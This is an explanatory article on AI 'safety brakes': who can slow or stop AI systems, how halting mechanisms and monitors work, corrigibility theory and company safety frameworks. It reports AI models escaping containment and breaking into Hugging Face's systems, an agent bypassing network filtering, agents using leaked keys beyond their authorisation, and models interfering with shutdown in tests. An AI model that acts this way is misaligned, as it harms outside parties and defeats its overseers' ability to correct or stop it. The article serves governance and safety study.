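# Safety brakes for AI: who can slow or stop an AI system, and who should decide

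## What a safety brake for AI is and where the idea came from

A safety brake for AI is any technical control or legal power that can slow, suspend or shut down an AI system. It can be a software command that cuts a model off from its users or a government agency's order to the company that runs the model. Lawmakers and reporters often say "kill switch" instead. Microsoft proposed safety brakes to American lawmakers in May 2023, with power grids and water systems in mind. By 2026 legislators were applying the idea to the general-purpose models behind chatbots and coding tools. People disagree about who should control such a brake and whether promises by the companies can take the place of a law.

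### The basic terms

An AI model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a typed question, and produces an output, such as an answer or a piece of code. Engineers train it on billions or trillions of examples rather than writing its rules by hand. During training, an algorithm adjusts the connections inside the model whenever the model makes a mistake. Numbers called weights record the strength of those connections. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

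Developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). The first stage of training alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

Inference is the running of a trained model. It happens each time someone asks a chatbot to plan a trip, or an AI agent works out its next move. An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser, and a goal to pursue over many steps. Deployment means making a model available for use, either to the public or internally, to the developer's own staff. Outsiders know little about internal use.

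Bengio and colleagues also distinguish models from systems. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. A brake can act on either, but switching off one system leaves the model running in all the others that use it.

How much of a model's use a brake can stop depends on who has the weights. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can stop the model from running for everyone. It cannot do that with an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights and run them. Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall such a model after its release and that its safeguards are easier to remove.

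A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. When leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023, the term meant models more advanced than those already on the market, with OpenAI's GPT-4 as the benchmark. Newer models have long since surpassed GPT-4, so any rule for frontier models needs a way to update its threshold.

### Microsoft's proposal of May 2023

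Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, gave lawmakers five recommendations in *Governing AI* (Smith, 2023), a policy paper dated 25 May 2023, shortly after a White House meeting with AI companies. The second was to require safety brakes for AI that controls critical infrastructure: electricity grids, water systems, emergency response and city traffic.

The government would begin by defining the class of systems that need a brake. Smith suggested looking for AI that makes decisions affecting large networks, handles physical inputs and outputs, runs at least partly on its own, and could cause large-scale harm. American officials could start from the 16 critical infrastructure sectors that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, had already identified. But Smith did not want to cover all software in those sectors. A power company's customer service chatbot, for instance, would not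 need as much protection.

Developers would then have to design the brake into the system. Smith did not specify how, since the engineering would vary from one system to the next, but he wanted every system to detect and avoid unintended consequences. It should also be possible to disengage or deactivate any system when it behaves in unintended ways.

The operator, such as an electricity company or a traffic authority, would then take over, testing the system in the setting where it would run and monitoring it afterwards. A model that had passed general tests would still need this review, because the same model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another.

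The last step would restrict AI that runs designated infrastructure to licensed data centres. To get a licence, a data centre's owner would have to provide a separate way to intervene, so that someone could still stop the AI from there if the brake in the application failed. Microsoft sells data-centre capacity, so the condition could look self-serving. Smith answered that licences need not go to large cloud companies and that infrastructure operators could build their own qualifying facilities.

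He was less clear about who should build the brake. In the foreword he gave that duty to operators, but in the detailed steps he gave it to developers. By September he had decided that developers should build the brake, and that the businesses that deploy the system should test it and prove they can work the brake. This division of duties affects who is responsible if the brake fails.

### Elevators and circuit breakers

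The proposal compares AI safety brakes to those on elevators, which the public thought too dangerous to ride in the 1850s. At the World's Fair in New York in 1854, Elisha Otis had his elevator hoisted above a crowd and cut the cable, and a brake caught the car at once.

In *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, his written testimony to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 12 September 2023, Smith (2023) returned to Otis and added that cities later began to require the brakes in their building codes. He also cited circuit breakers, emergency brakes on school buses and collision-avoidance systems in aircraft. He argued that in each case a failure could do serious or widespread harm, so governments made suppliers install a back-up and made sure that people could use it. He conceded that few AI systems yet had that kind of control over critical infrastructure, but did not think this was a reason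 to wait.

GeekWire, a technology news site, led its report that day with the elevator example. In his spoken statement, however, Smith compared the brake to the circuit breaker found in every home, according to the official record, the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025).

Elevator brakes and circuit breakers act automatically, while the emergency brake on a bus needs a driver who decides to use it. Smith wanted AI to have both kinds of safeguard, with systems that detect their own failures and people who can step in. The comparison is weakest for the automatic kind. A mechanism can reliably detect a snapped cable because it is a single physical event, but "unintended behavior" in an AI system is much harder to define, let alone detect, and the system may be well into a task before anyone notices a problem.

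Another difference is that an AI might work around its brake, which an elevator cannot do. Smith raised this objection himself in the May paper, asking whether an AI more capable than people might override its brakes or predict how humans would respond. He answered by citing tests by the Alignment Research Center, an outside research group, which had examined GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for the ability to evade human oversight and become hard to shut down, and found that neither was capable enough. This result applied to the models of early 2023 and gave no assurance that a brake would hold against a stronger one. Smith presented it as a finding about those models, and called for continued research and industry-wide testing.

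People on more than one side of the argument about law can cite the Otis story. Otis built his brake before any code required it, because he had a machine to sell and the public was nervous. Later codes required brakes even from builders who had no such reason to install them.

### From power grids to general-purpose models

The hearing in September 2023 had already covered more than infrastructure. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had circulated a legislative framework that called for licences for companies that develop high-risk AI, an independent oversight body, protections for national and economic security, transparency about AI models, and liability for companies whose products cause harm. Smith supported the framework. He told the senators that frontier models should need a government licence before release, much as a driver needs one before taking a car on the road. He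 told GeekWire afterwards that a licensing system should not slow innovation and that more than a few companies should be able to get through it.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's record shows that the other two witnesses disagreed with him for opposing reasons. William Dally, chief scientist at the chipmaker Nvidia, called uncontrollable artificial general intelligence "science fiction". He argued that a model produces only outputs, so safety means keeping a person between those outputs and anything that could do grievous harm. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, thought the danger lay in trusting industry. He called audits, transparency and ethical principles "half measures" that were necessary but no substitute for liability and firm legal limits.

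Dally's safeguard works as long as people stand in that gap. Developers have since built agents designed to act without someone approving every step, and an agent with internet access can do damage without controlling a power station. In 2023 Smith treated a brake for AI that runs infrastructure and a licence for the frontier model itself as separate instruments. Agents make that separation harder to maintain. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an expert report from Singapore's AI safety institute, includes "interruptibility" among ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

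The wider concern became concrete in July 2026, when OpenAI's models left the test environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. According to Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026), the breach was serious but had limited immediate consequences, and no law required OpenAI to disclose it. OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, describes the intrusion as the most severe activity of its kind that OpenAI has identified from its models. The main driver was a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

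Several observers described the July incident to Booth as a warning shot, and he reported that they saw it as the first real case of loss of control. Whether it was one depends on the definition. Loss of control ordinarily means that an AI system acts against the intentions of its developer or operator and they cannot readily correct it. The incident fits that description for as long as the models were at large. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a system is outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and in February 2026 they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for that. The incident does not refute their judgment, since OpenAI eventually stepped in, but it shows that models can do real damage to an outside company while falling well short of the stricter definition.

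Microsoft's 2023 proposal would not have covered these models, because they controlled no grid or water supply and no infrastructure operator had installed them. Roll Call reported in *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* that two members of Congress introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would apply to AI systems based on the cost of the computing used to develop them, regardless of what they control.

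### Four questions to ask of any brake

Proposals that share the name "safety brake" or "kill switch" can have very little else in common. Four questions bring out the differences:

1. What does it stop?
2. What triggers it?
3. Who pulls it?
4. Who checks that it worked?

A brake can stop one user's account, one application, all inference on a model, a training run or an entire data centre. Smith's first layer would stop the application that runs the traffic lights and leave the underlying model available elsewhere. That is an advantage if the fault is in the application, but a fault in the model would remain in every other product that uses it.

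The trigger may be a measurement, an alarm or somebody's judgement. All of these need someone or something to be watching, because a shutdown control is little use while nobody knows there is anything to shut down. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company closely monitors agents used internally on Codex, its coding platform, but that models under evaluation run on a separate system without monitoring by default. Hugging Face said the agents had been at work over a weekend.

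The people with the authority to stop an AI system can be different from the people with the means to do it. A government official may have the power to order a shutdown, but the company's engineers have to carry it out. Under Smith's plan, the infrastructure operator would act first, with the data-centre owner as the fallback. OpenAI has had both the authority and the controls to stop its internal models. On 20 July 2026, the day before it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, it revealed that it had shut down a different internal deployment that had escaped its restricted environment.

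Checking is the easiest part to neglect, because an untested brake looks the same as a working one until someone needs it. TechSpot reported in *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) that an automatic shutdown at OpenAI failed in September 2026 and a person stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Smith had wanted the businesses that deploy a system to test its brake periodically. In the May paper he also wanted government to make sure those tests took place.

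Views on who should control the brake differ mostly over the last two questions. Under self-governance, companies set, apply and check their own rules. Under supervised self-regulation, an industry body writes and enforces the rules, and a government agency can overrule it. Under statute, the legislature writes the duty into law, and public authorities can penalise a company that fails to meet it.

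The White House commitments of July 2023 were a form of self-governance, although the companies made them to a government. Microsoft was among the first to sign. Smith told the Senate that the commitments were a strong foundation but that the country also needed laws to build on them. He had made the same case in the May paper, writing that guardrails for AI "should not be left to technology companies alone".

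## How a running AI model is slowed or stopped

Different people can interrupt a running model at different points, from the passwords it uses to the power supply of the building it runs in. Intervening close to the fault disrupts little else. Intervening at the servers or the power supply stops more of the model's use but also halts unrelated work.

Suppose a company has an AI agent that pays its suppliers' invoices, and one morning the agent starts sending money to the wrong accounts.

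### Cutting an agent's permissions

The company operating the agent can act first. The software that turns the model's output into actions such as bank transfers needs credentials (passwords or digital keys) to identify the agent to other systems. The company can revoke the agent's key to the bank, remove its payment tool or end the program that runs it. New payments then usually stop within seconds, but if the bank issues temporary passes, these may stay valid for an hour or so after the company cancels the key. These steps don't recover money already sent, and the model keeps running for its other users.

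A milder option is to let the agent prepare payments and have a person approve them. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI does something similar with its own staff. Employees who use its coding tool Codex must generally turn on Auto-Review, which picks out operations that look risky and hands them back to the user.

Operators can only revoke permissions they know about. TechSpot reported that OpenAI's agents had used developer keys found online to access US Census Bureau data. In such a case, only the key's owner or the agency that accepts the key can cut off access. Companies also lose track of the agents themselves. McEachran (2026) reported in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, complained that agents are "running loose in our networks". Gottheimer was speaking in support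 of the Stop Rogue AI Act, a September 2026 bill that would have NIST, the US standards institute, write standards for controlling agents.

### What the provider can do

The provider is the company that runs the model on its servers and sells access to it. It has a wider choice of measures than the operator. The AI Kill Switch Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, lists most of them and would have the homeland security secretary consider rules that fit the measure to how severe and how immediate the risk is. Applied to the invoice agent, they would work like this:

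| Measure | What changes | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the rate | The agent gets fewer answers per minute | Everything, but more slowly |
| Suspend an account | The company loses access to the model | All other customers' use |
| Disable a capability | The model can no longer run code, for example, or call outside tools | Ordinary questions and answers |
| Fall back to an older model | Requests go to an earlier version | The service, with different and perhaps weaker results |
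| Stop inference | The provider's servers produce no more output from the model | Copies that others hold, and programs the agent has already started |

A provider can slow or stop a running model by changing settings on machines it controls, and the change takes effect as soon as the servers load it. Deciding whether to stop the model usually takes longer, so a rate limit is useful in the meantime. An agent that makes 60 bad payments an hour would make six at a tenth of the speed, and if the alarm turns out to be false, the customer has lost only some time.

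Suspending an account stops a careless customer more reliably than a determined one, who can open another. OpenAI therefore uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for patterns across accounts after the models have been used, as 日本時事新聞 reported. They search for people who use the models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, or who try to copy them, and for misbehaviour by the models themselves. This is slower than an automatic block, but it can catch someone whose requests look harmless one at a time.

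Disabling a capability is harder than it looks in the table, because the provider has to separate dangerous uses from useful ones. For example, the ability to find holes in a bank's software is useful to both thieves and the bank's own security team. OpenAI partly addresses this by reserving its strongest cyber-defence and life-science capabilities for experts it has vetted, through programmes called Daybreak and Rosalind.

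Falling back to an older model keeps the service running if the older model does not have the same fault and the provider has enough servers ready to run it. Customers may still have trouble, because software that a company has tuned to one version can misread another version's answers.

### Halting a research job

A model can do harm before any customer uses it, as the Hugging Face attack of July 2026 showed. In reinforcement learning, a common stage of training, the model attempts a task many times, often using tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code. A grader scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model is therefore already acting while engineers are still training it. Nobody reads each step, and only the developer can halt the training run.

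The failed shutdown at OpenAI in September 2026 began with a job of this kind. An agent on a training task found a gap in the filtering that should have kept it offline and sent questions to an outside chatbot. TechSpot reported that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The problem was thus noticed quickly, and the alert had already been raised for nearly all of the two and a half hours that followed.

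OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping research jobs, which it describes in *Control Room*. The system stops a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt. It is part of the layered safeguards in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a document of 18 November 2026 that covers models from training to public release.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how OpenAI can stop a model during training. Monitoring models check its reasoning and actions. If they find a problem, they raise an alarm or pause the job directly, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests inference, the software that runs the model finds that the job no longer has permission and refuses the request. Without inference, the agent cannot take another step.

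The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the servers store permissions briefly in a local cache instead of checking with Control Room at every request. A job can continue until its cached permission expires. OpenAI says it is working to eliminate the delay.

Control Room acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function into the program for an experiment. It also "fails closed", meaning that if it breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests from the jobs it covers until it is working again. Otis's elevator brake worked on the same principle: the tension of the rope held the brake open, so the brake engaged if the rope broke. But a fault in Control Room can halt all of OpenAI's frontier research at once, which gives the company a constant reason to loosen the fail-closed rule.

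Control Room covers research. OpenAI says its public services run on a more centralised system with separate arrangements for taking models down in an emergency, so the 35-second figure does not cover ChatGPT. OpenAI built the brake, decides when to use it and supplied the figure for its speed.

#### An illustration: what a fleet of agents does in 35 seconds

Thirty-five seconds is very little time for one agent, but a large group can do a lot in it. 日本時事新聞 noted that OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. For illustration, we can assume that each of 10,000 agents produces 50 tokens a second (a token is a piece of text, about three-quarters of an English word on average) and takes one action, such as running a command, every ten seconds. These are round numbers, and real rates vary widely.

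- Text: 10,000 agents × 50 tokens × 35 seconds = 17.5 million tokens, or about 13 million words.
- Actions: 10,000 agents × 3.5 actions = 35,000 actions.

A single agent at the same rates would write about 1,300 words and take three or four actions.

Those 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automatic monitor decides to stop the job. When a halt is this fast, most of the remaining danger lies in the delay before that decision. In September, up to 18 minutes passed before a person acknowledged the alert. In 18 minutes this imaginary fleet would take 1.08 million actions, about 30 times as many as during the halt itself, and in two and a half hours it would take 9 million.

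In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set targets for responding to concerning activity. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging the activity. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the job. This sensibly puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, but the two steps together could take an hour. By November, OpenAI had added an automatic stop for research jobs in which a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet.

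Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of that used for the inference being monitored. Detectors that need little computing power inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which are slower and need more. Some of the evidence comes from the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, and a model is much easier to catch cheating if it writes down its intention to do so.

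#### What a halted job leaves behind

Refusing inference requests stops the model from making new decisions, but it does not stop programs the agent has already launched or take back messages it has sent or files it has copied. To stop running programs, engineers also have to close the agent's sandbox, the sealed-off computing environment in which it works.

A halted training run is easy to restart. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals, so they may lose only the work done since the last copy. But a model restored from a checkpoint may still have the bad behavior that prompted the halt. TechSpot reported that after the September escape, OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a fresh run with improvements instead.

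A halt can also be selective. After the July attack, OpenAI paused only the frontier model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It examined each run before letting it resume.

### Cutting the power

If the developer cannot or will not slow or stop the model, the owner of the data centre can. The owner may be the developer itself, but is often a cloud company or a firm that specialises in leasing data centres. Microsoft's 2023 plan for infrastructure relied on the data centre as the fallback.

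The owner can disconnect the machines from the network or turn off their electricity. Disconnection stops an agent from affecting anything outside the building and preserves the contents of the computers' memory for investigators. Turning off the electricity is more certain but cruder. It takes effect at once if staff also isolate the batteries and generators that keep the machines running when the main supply fails.

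A power cut leaves the weights intact on disk, so the model can run again later. But it can destroy records that exist only in memory. This could be a problem under the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require a company that receives a shutdown order to preserve the model's weights and activity records. Other customers in the same building also lose service, and the model keeps running wherever else the developer has installed it.

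### Controls built into chips

Some researchers want to build a brake into the specialised chips that run AI models. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers set out the idea in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In one version, a protected part of the chip checks for a valid digital licence. Each licence expires, and if the chip's owner doesn't renew it, the chip slows down or stops working.

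Whoever signs the licences can stop the chips. That could be the chip's manufacturer, a government agency or an international body, which makes the proposal politically very different from a switch in the developer's own control room. Licensing is also much slower. If a licence lasts 30 days, a chip can keep running for up to 30 days after the signer refuses to renew it. One-hour licences would stop chips sooner, but a short breakdown at the licensing office could then halt every chip that depends on it, including those in hospitals.

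With a simple licence check, the lock would also block every use of the chip, whether it was running a dangerous agent or forecasting the weather. It would not affect chips already in use without a lock. Nor would it stop owners who found a way to break it, and they would have physical possession of the chip and plenty of time to try.

A related proposal would verify where chips are, mainly to enforce export rules. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds comes from a chip at most 1,500 kilometres away. This would help a government find chips but would not stop them from running.

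Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, opposes built-in switches. David Reber, its chief security officer, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025) that they would help hackers and hostile governments. The objection is strong against a chip that obeys a remote "off" command, because anyone who steals the ability to send that command can turn off other people's computers. It is weaker against a licence that expires, because there is no command to steal, though an attacker could still steal the key that signs the licences or block their delivery.

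### Training a model to accept being stopped

All these controls act on the model from outside, and they work better if the model does not resist. A system that pursues almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, even without fear or a wish to survive, because it cannot finish the task afterwards. In tests, researchers have sometimes seen models interfere with shutdown.

Developers try to train away a model's tendency to keep working when told to stop. They can show the model examples of an agent that stops when told to, reports what it has done and hands back control. In reinforcement learning, they can reward the same behaviour and penalise attempts to get round a restriction. But most of training rewards finishing the task. A model may learn to stop in the situations it met in training and still continue in an unfamiliar one, where it treats the instruction to stop as an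 obstacle to the task.

Interrupting an AI system while it is learning can change what it learns in ways nobody intended. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong gave an example in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). A robot can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside, and fetching earns more reward. But it often rains, and then a person shuts the robot down and carries it in. The robot loses reward on those days and learns to stay indoors, although the person was only responding to the rain. Orseau and Armstrong showed that some learning methods avoid this bias and that engineers can modify others to avoid it.

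Another idea is to make the machine indifferent to shutdown. Suppose it expects 10 points for finishing a task and none if someone stops it. It then has a reason to keep people away from the switch. If the designers also give it 10 points for being stopped, that reason disappears. The two rewards must be equal, because with 12 points for being stopped, the machine would do better by provoking people into stopping it. *Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares and colleagues, describes a further problem with such schemes. A machine that is indifferent to being stopped has no reason to keep the switch working, or to build one into any new system it creates.

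In a November document reported by 日本時事新聞, OpenAI said that with current research methods, alignment by itself cannot yet prevent harm during the research stage. Alignment here means training a model to behave as its developers intend. During the research stage, the company puts more weight on containment and monitoring.

### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell asked in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) whether a machine could have a reason of its own not to disable its off switch. In their model, the machine's goal is to do what its human wants, but it is unsure what that is. It can take an action it is considering, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

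Say the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The expected value of each choice is then:

- Act: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switch off: 0
- Defer to a human who judges correctly: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The machine does better by deferring to the human, who lets good actions through and blocks bad ones. It also benefits from the off switch, because it gets information about what the human wants when the human reaches for the switch. This gives the machine a reason to defer without a special rule about obeying.

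The result depends heavily on its assumptions, including that the machine is uncertain about the action's value. In the same example, a machine that is sure the action is worth +10 expects 10 from acting and 10 from deferring, so it has no reason to prefer deferring. Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that a machine whose designers gave it a mistaken picture of human values can ignore a shutdown instruction because it is confident that it knows better.

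The human also has to judge well. If the human is wrong 20% of the time in either direction, deferring in the original example is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.2 × (−20) = 3.2, which is still better than 0. But if a more confident machine gives the good outcome a probability of 0.9, acting is worth 7 and deferring to the same human is worth 6.8, so the machine should act without asking. A machine will therefore have less reason to defer as it grows more capable and more confident than its overseers, which is when people would most want the brake to work.

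Asking a human must also not reduce the payoff too much. In the first example, deferring stops being worthwhile once waiting lowers the payoff by more than 6. The human also has to be able to see what the machine is proposing, without the machine steering the decision. One person might manage this when checking a single action, but nobody can do it for 35,000 actions in 35 seconds.

Today's language models are unlike the machine in the game because developers do not build them to calculate expected values from explicit uncertainty about what people want. The game is therefore better evidence about how to design future systems than about how current ones will behave.

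### Where a shutdown does not reach

Almost none of the controls described so far work on downloaded weights. A downloaded copy runs without contacting the developer, so the developer has no account to suspend and no requests to refuse. Websites that host the files can remove them, but this prevents only later downloads from those sites. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. Nobody has a full list of the copies either, because anyone with a copy can make more. These limits matter more because the best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by months rather than years.

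Stolen weights create the same problem, and copying them can be quick. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up roughly one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and would take about 13 minutes to transfer at ten gigabits a second. Running the copy is harder, because a model of that size needs a server with several expensive chips. A government could look for those chips or press the companies that rent them out. Two provisions of the AI Kill Switch Act deal with weights, but neither could bring back a copy. One treats a model that gains unauthorised access to its own weights as a case of loss of control. The other would have the secretary consider how companies release their weights when deciding which systems the law covers.

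Even a closed model may run in many places. In a job advertisement for its infrastructure team, OpenAI describes running its models' workloads on capacity from large cloud companies, shared data centres and other outside operators. OpenAI's developer documentation, which includes its *Changelog*, has guides for using its services through two rivals' platforms, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. An order to stop a model everywhere has to reach every one of these systems, and someone has to confirm that the model has stopped on each one. If a government seized or switched off one data centre, the traffic might simply move to another, because engineers design cloud services to keep running when a data centre is lost.

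The last limit is the harm that stopping a model can cause. McEachran warns that a kill switch could disrupt daily operations around the world and that organisations need a plan for it. The company with the invoice agent can pay its suppliers by hand for a week. A hospital that uses a model to sort urgent cases, or an electricity company that uses one to balance supply, might do more harm by stopping a faulty model suddenly than by running it for another hour under close watch. This is why the AI Kill Switch Act would have the secretary consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether an operation could move to a backup. The backup has to exist beforehand, and the people who would run it need practice. An organisation that has let go of the staff who once did the work by hand may find that stopping the model would do too much harm.

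## The case for leaving the brake with the companies

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers already has the fastest means of stopping it. Supporters of self-governance would also let the developer decide whether to do so. Each company would publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards or a halt. It would answer for its choices to customers, investors, staff and the courts.

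In 2026, the strongest support for leaving the brake with the companies has come from the White House. When six companies signed the Accord, a set of voluntary commitments, in September, President Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). His adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said "Safety is how trust is earned" and saw no conflict between safety and business.

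The heads of the leading AI companies tend to want more than that. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the fullest argument that companies can influence others by example in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but he also outlines a federal law there. The strongest version of the case therefore relies partly on arguments from people who do not accept its conclusion.

### Knowledge and speed

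Developers usually learn what a model can do before anyone else. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's model Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's staff had the model, the test results and the skill to interpret them, and an official would have needed all three to reach the same finding.

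Some limits depend on facts that are even harder to see from outside. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a threshold for models that automate AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. AI can also cross it by doubling the pace of progress, with signs of still greater acceleration to come. If computing power and the efficiency of its use each triple in a normal year, the gain is ninefold, and two years' progress in one would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). To judge whether that has happened, someone has to see the company's experiments and unreleased models.

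This advantage is real but not complete. Hugging Face was the first to announce the July attack.

Companies can also act sooner than governments. OpenAI can stop a research job in under a minute, whereas a government would first have to learn of the problem, establish the facts and issue an order. A company can act on a suspicion without having to satisfy a court. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified in its policy that it may pause development whenever it thinks fit, even where the policy does not require it (Anthropic, 2026). In November it postponed its next model by six weeks, and Amodei said the delay could grow if he was disappointed with progress on safety by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

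All this is a good reason for the developer to have a brake, but a weaker reason for nobody else to have one. A government power to order a halt would not delay a company that already wanted to stop its system.

### Rules that change with the models

Statutes may make today's mistakes hard to correct, as Anthropic's own history illustrates. Its first policy, in September 2023, required stronger safeguards once a model could replicate and adapt on its own. A year later, the company decided that this ability, at the level it had in mind, did not require those safeguards, and made it a reason for further testing instead. It also stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, which might miss new dangers or indicate danger too early. If a legislature had copied the 2023 policy into law, every developer could have been bound by a rule that Anthropic had already dropped.

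Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and revised it four more times between April and July. One of the July changes covered the possibility that AI tools greatly speed up research while other sources of progress dry up, leaving the overall pace flat. Anthropic decided that this would not cross its threshold, which is meant to detect runaway acceleration. A company can settle a question like that in a few weeks, while a legislature might need years to amend a definition.

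Company frameworks can also serve as trial runs for legislation. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that they became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Supporters of self-governance can fairly take credit for that, but it also means that legislators decided to make some of the voluntary rules binding.

A company that can improve its own safety rules can also relax them. OpenAI once barred itself from releasing any model it rated above "medium" risk. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company dropped that approach in April 2025 and no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI may have had good reasons for both changes, but it did not need to persuade anyone else of them.

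A statute also doesn't have to contain the technical detail. It can impose a general duty and let an agency update the tests. The objection that laws freeze mistakes in place is therefore strong against a law that names a particular benchmark or amount of computing power, but much weaker against one that requires a company to show its model is safe. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly asks governments to set safeguards now and strengthen them as capabilities grow.

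### Reputation and liability

Amodei calls his theory that a company can influence others by example the "Race to the Top". When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some recruits join because of it. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he writes that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterward. He has seen similar effects with customers and the media.

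Investors may also reward caution. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose after it announced the November delay. But one rise in a share price is weak evidence, and a six-week delay requires little sacrifice. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that a company leading by example also draws its rivals into a faster race, which is a bad trade-off if its own safety practices are inadequate.

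Liability gives companies a financial reason to be careful, because under ordinary tort law a developer that fails to take reasonable care may have to pay for the resulting harm. Amodei wants to keep that rule but thinks it is not enough without regulation. Mowshowitz agrees, because "the incentives do not line up".

Liability works much better for harms that a company could afford to pay for than for very large disasters. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, and its developer is worth $1 trillion. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer cannot lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only $1 billion. A safeguard that costs $5 billion and removes the risk would be well worth the money for society, but the shareholders would lose money on it.

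### How a safety framework works as a brake

A framework needs four parts to work as a brake. It needs a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, and a test for whether a model has reached it. It also has to specify the safeguards needed for a model that reaches the threshold, and what the company will do if those safeguards are not ready.

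The published frameworks differ most in that last part:

| Company and version | Does a missing safeguard force a halt? | Who decides? | What if a rival moves first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Only for models that can automate AI research, and only in two competitive situations | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and an outside trust | The promise to delay ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
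| OpenAI, April 2025 | Yes: release waits at the "High" level, and development also stops at "Critical" | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group; a board committee oversees them | OpenAI may adjust its requirements |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Release waits for an approved safety case | An internal governance body | Its own adoption of the measures may depend on what other developers do |

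Anthropic dropped its broader promise to pause in February 2026. It now promises to delay in two situations. If it is clearly ahead of everyone else, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If all its competitors at its level have strong safeguards, it must delay until it matches them. Neither situation covers a close race against a rival with weak safeguards, where commercial pressure would be greatest.

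The company's reason is that if a careful developer stops while careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace of AI development. Under the policy, if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other companies' models already pose, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, must both approve the decision. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider a pause in situations that its promises do not cover.

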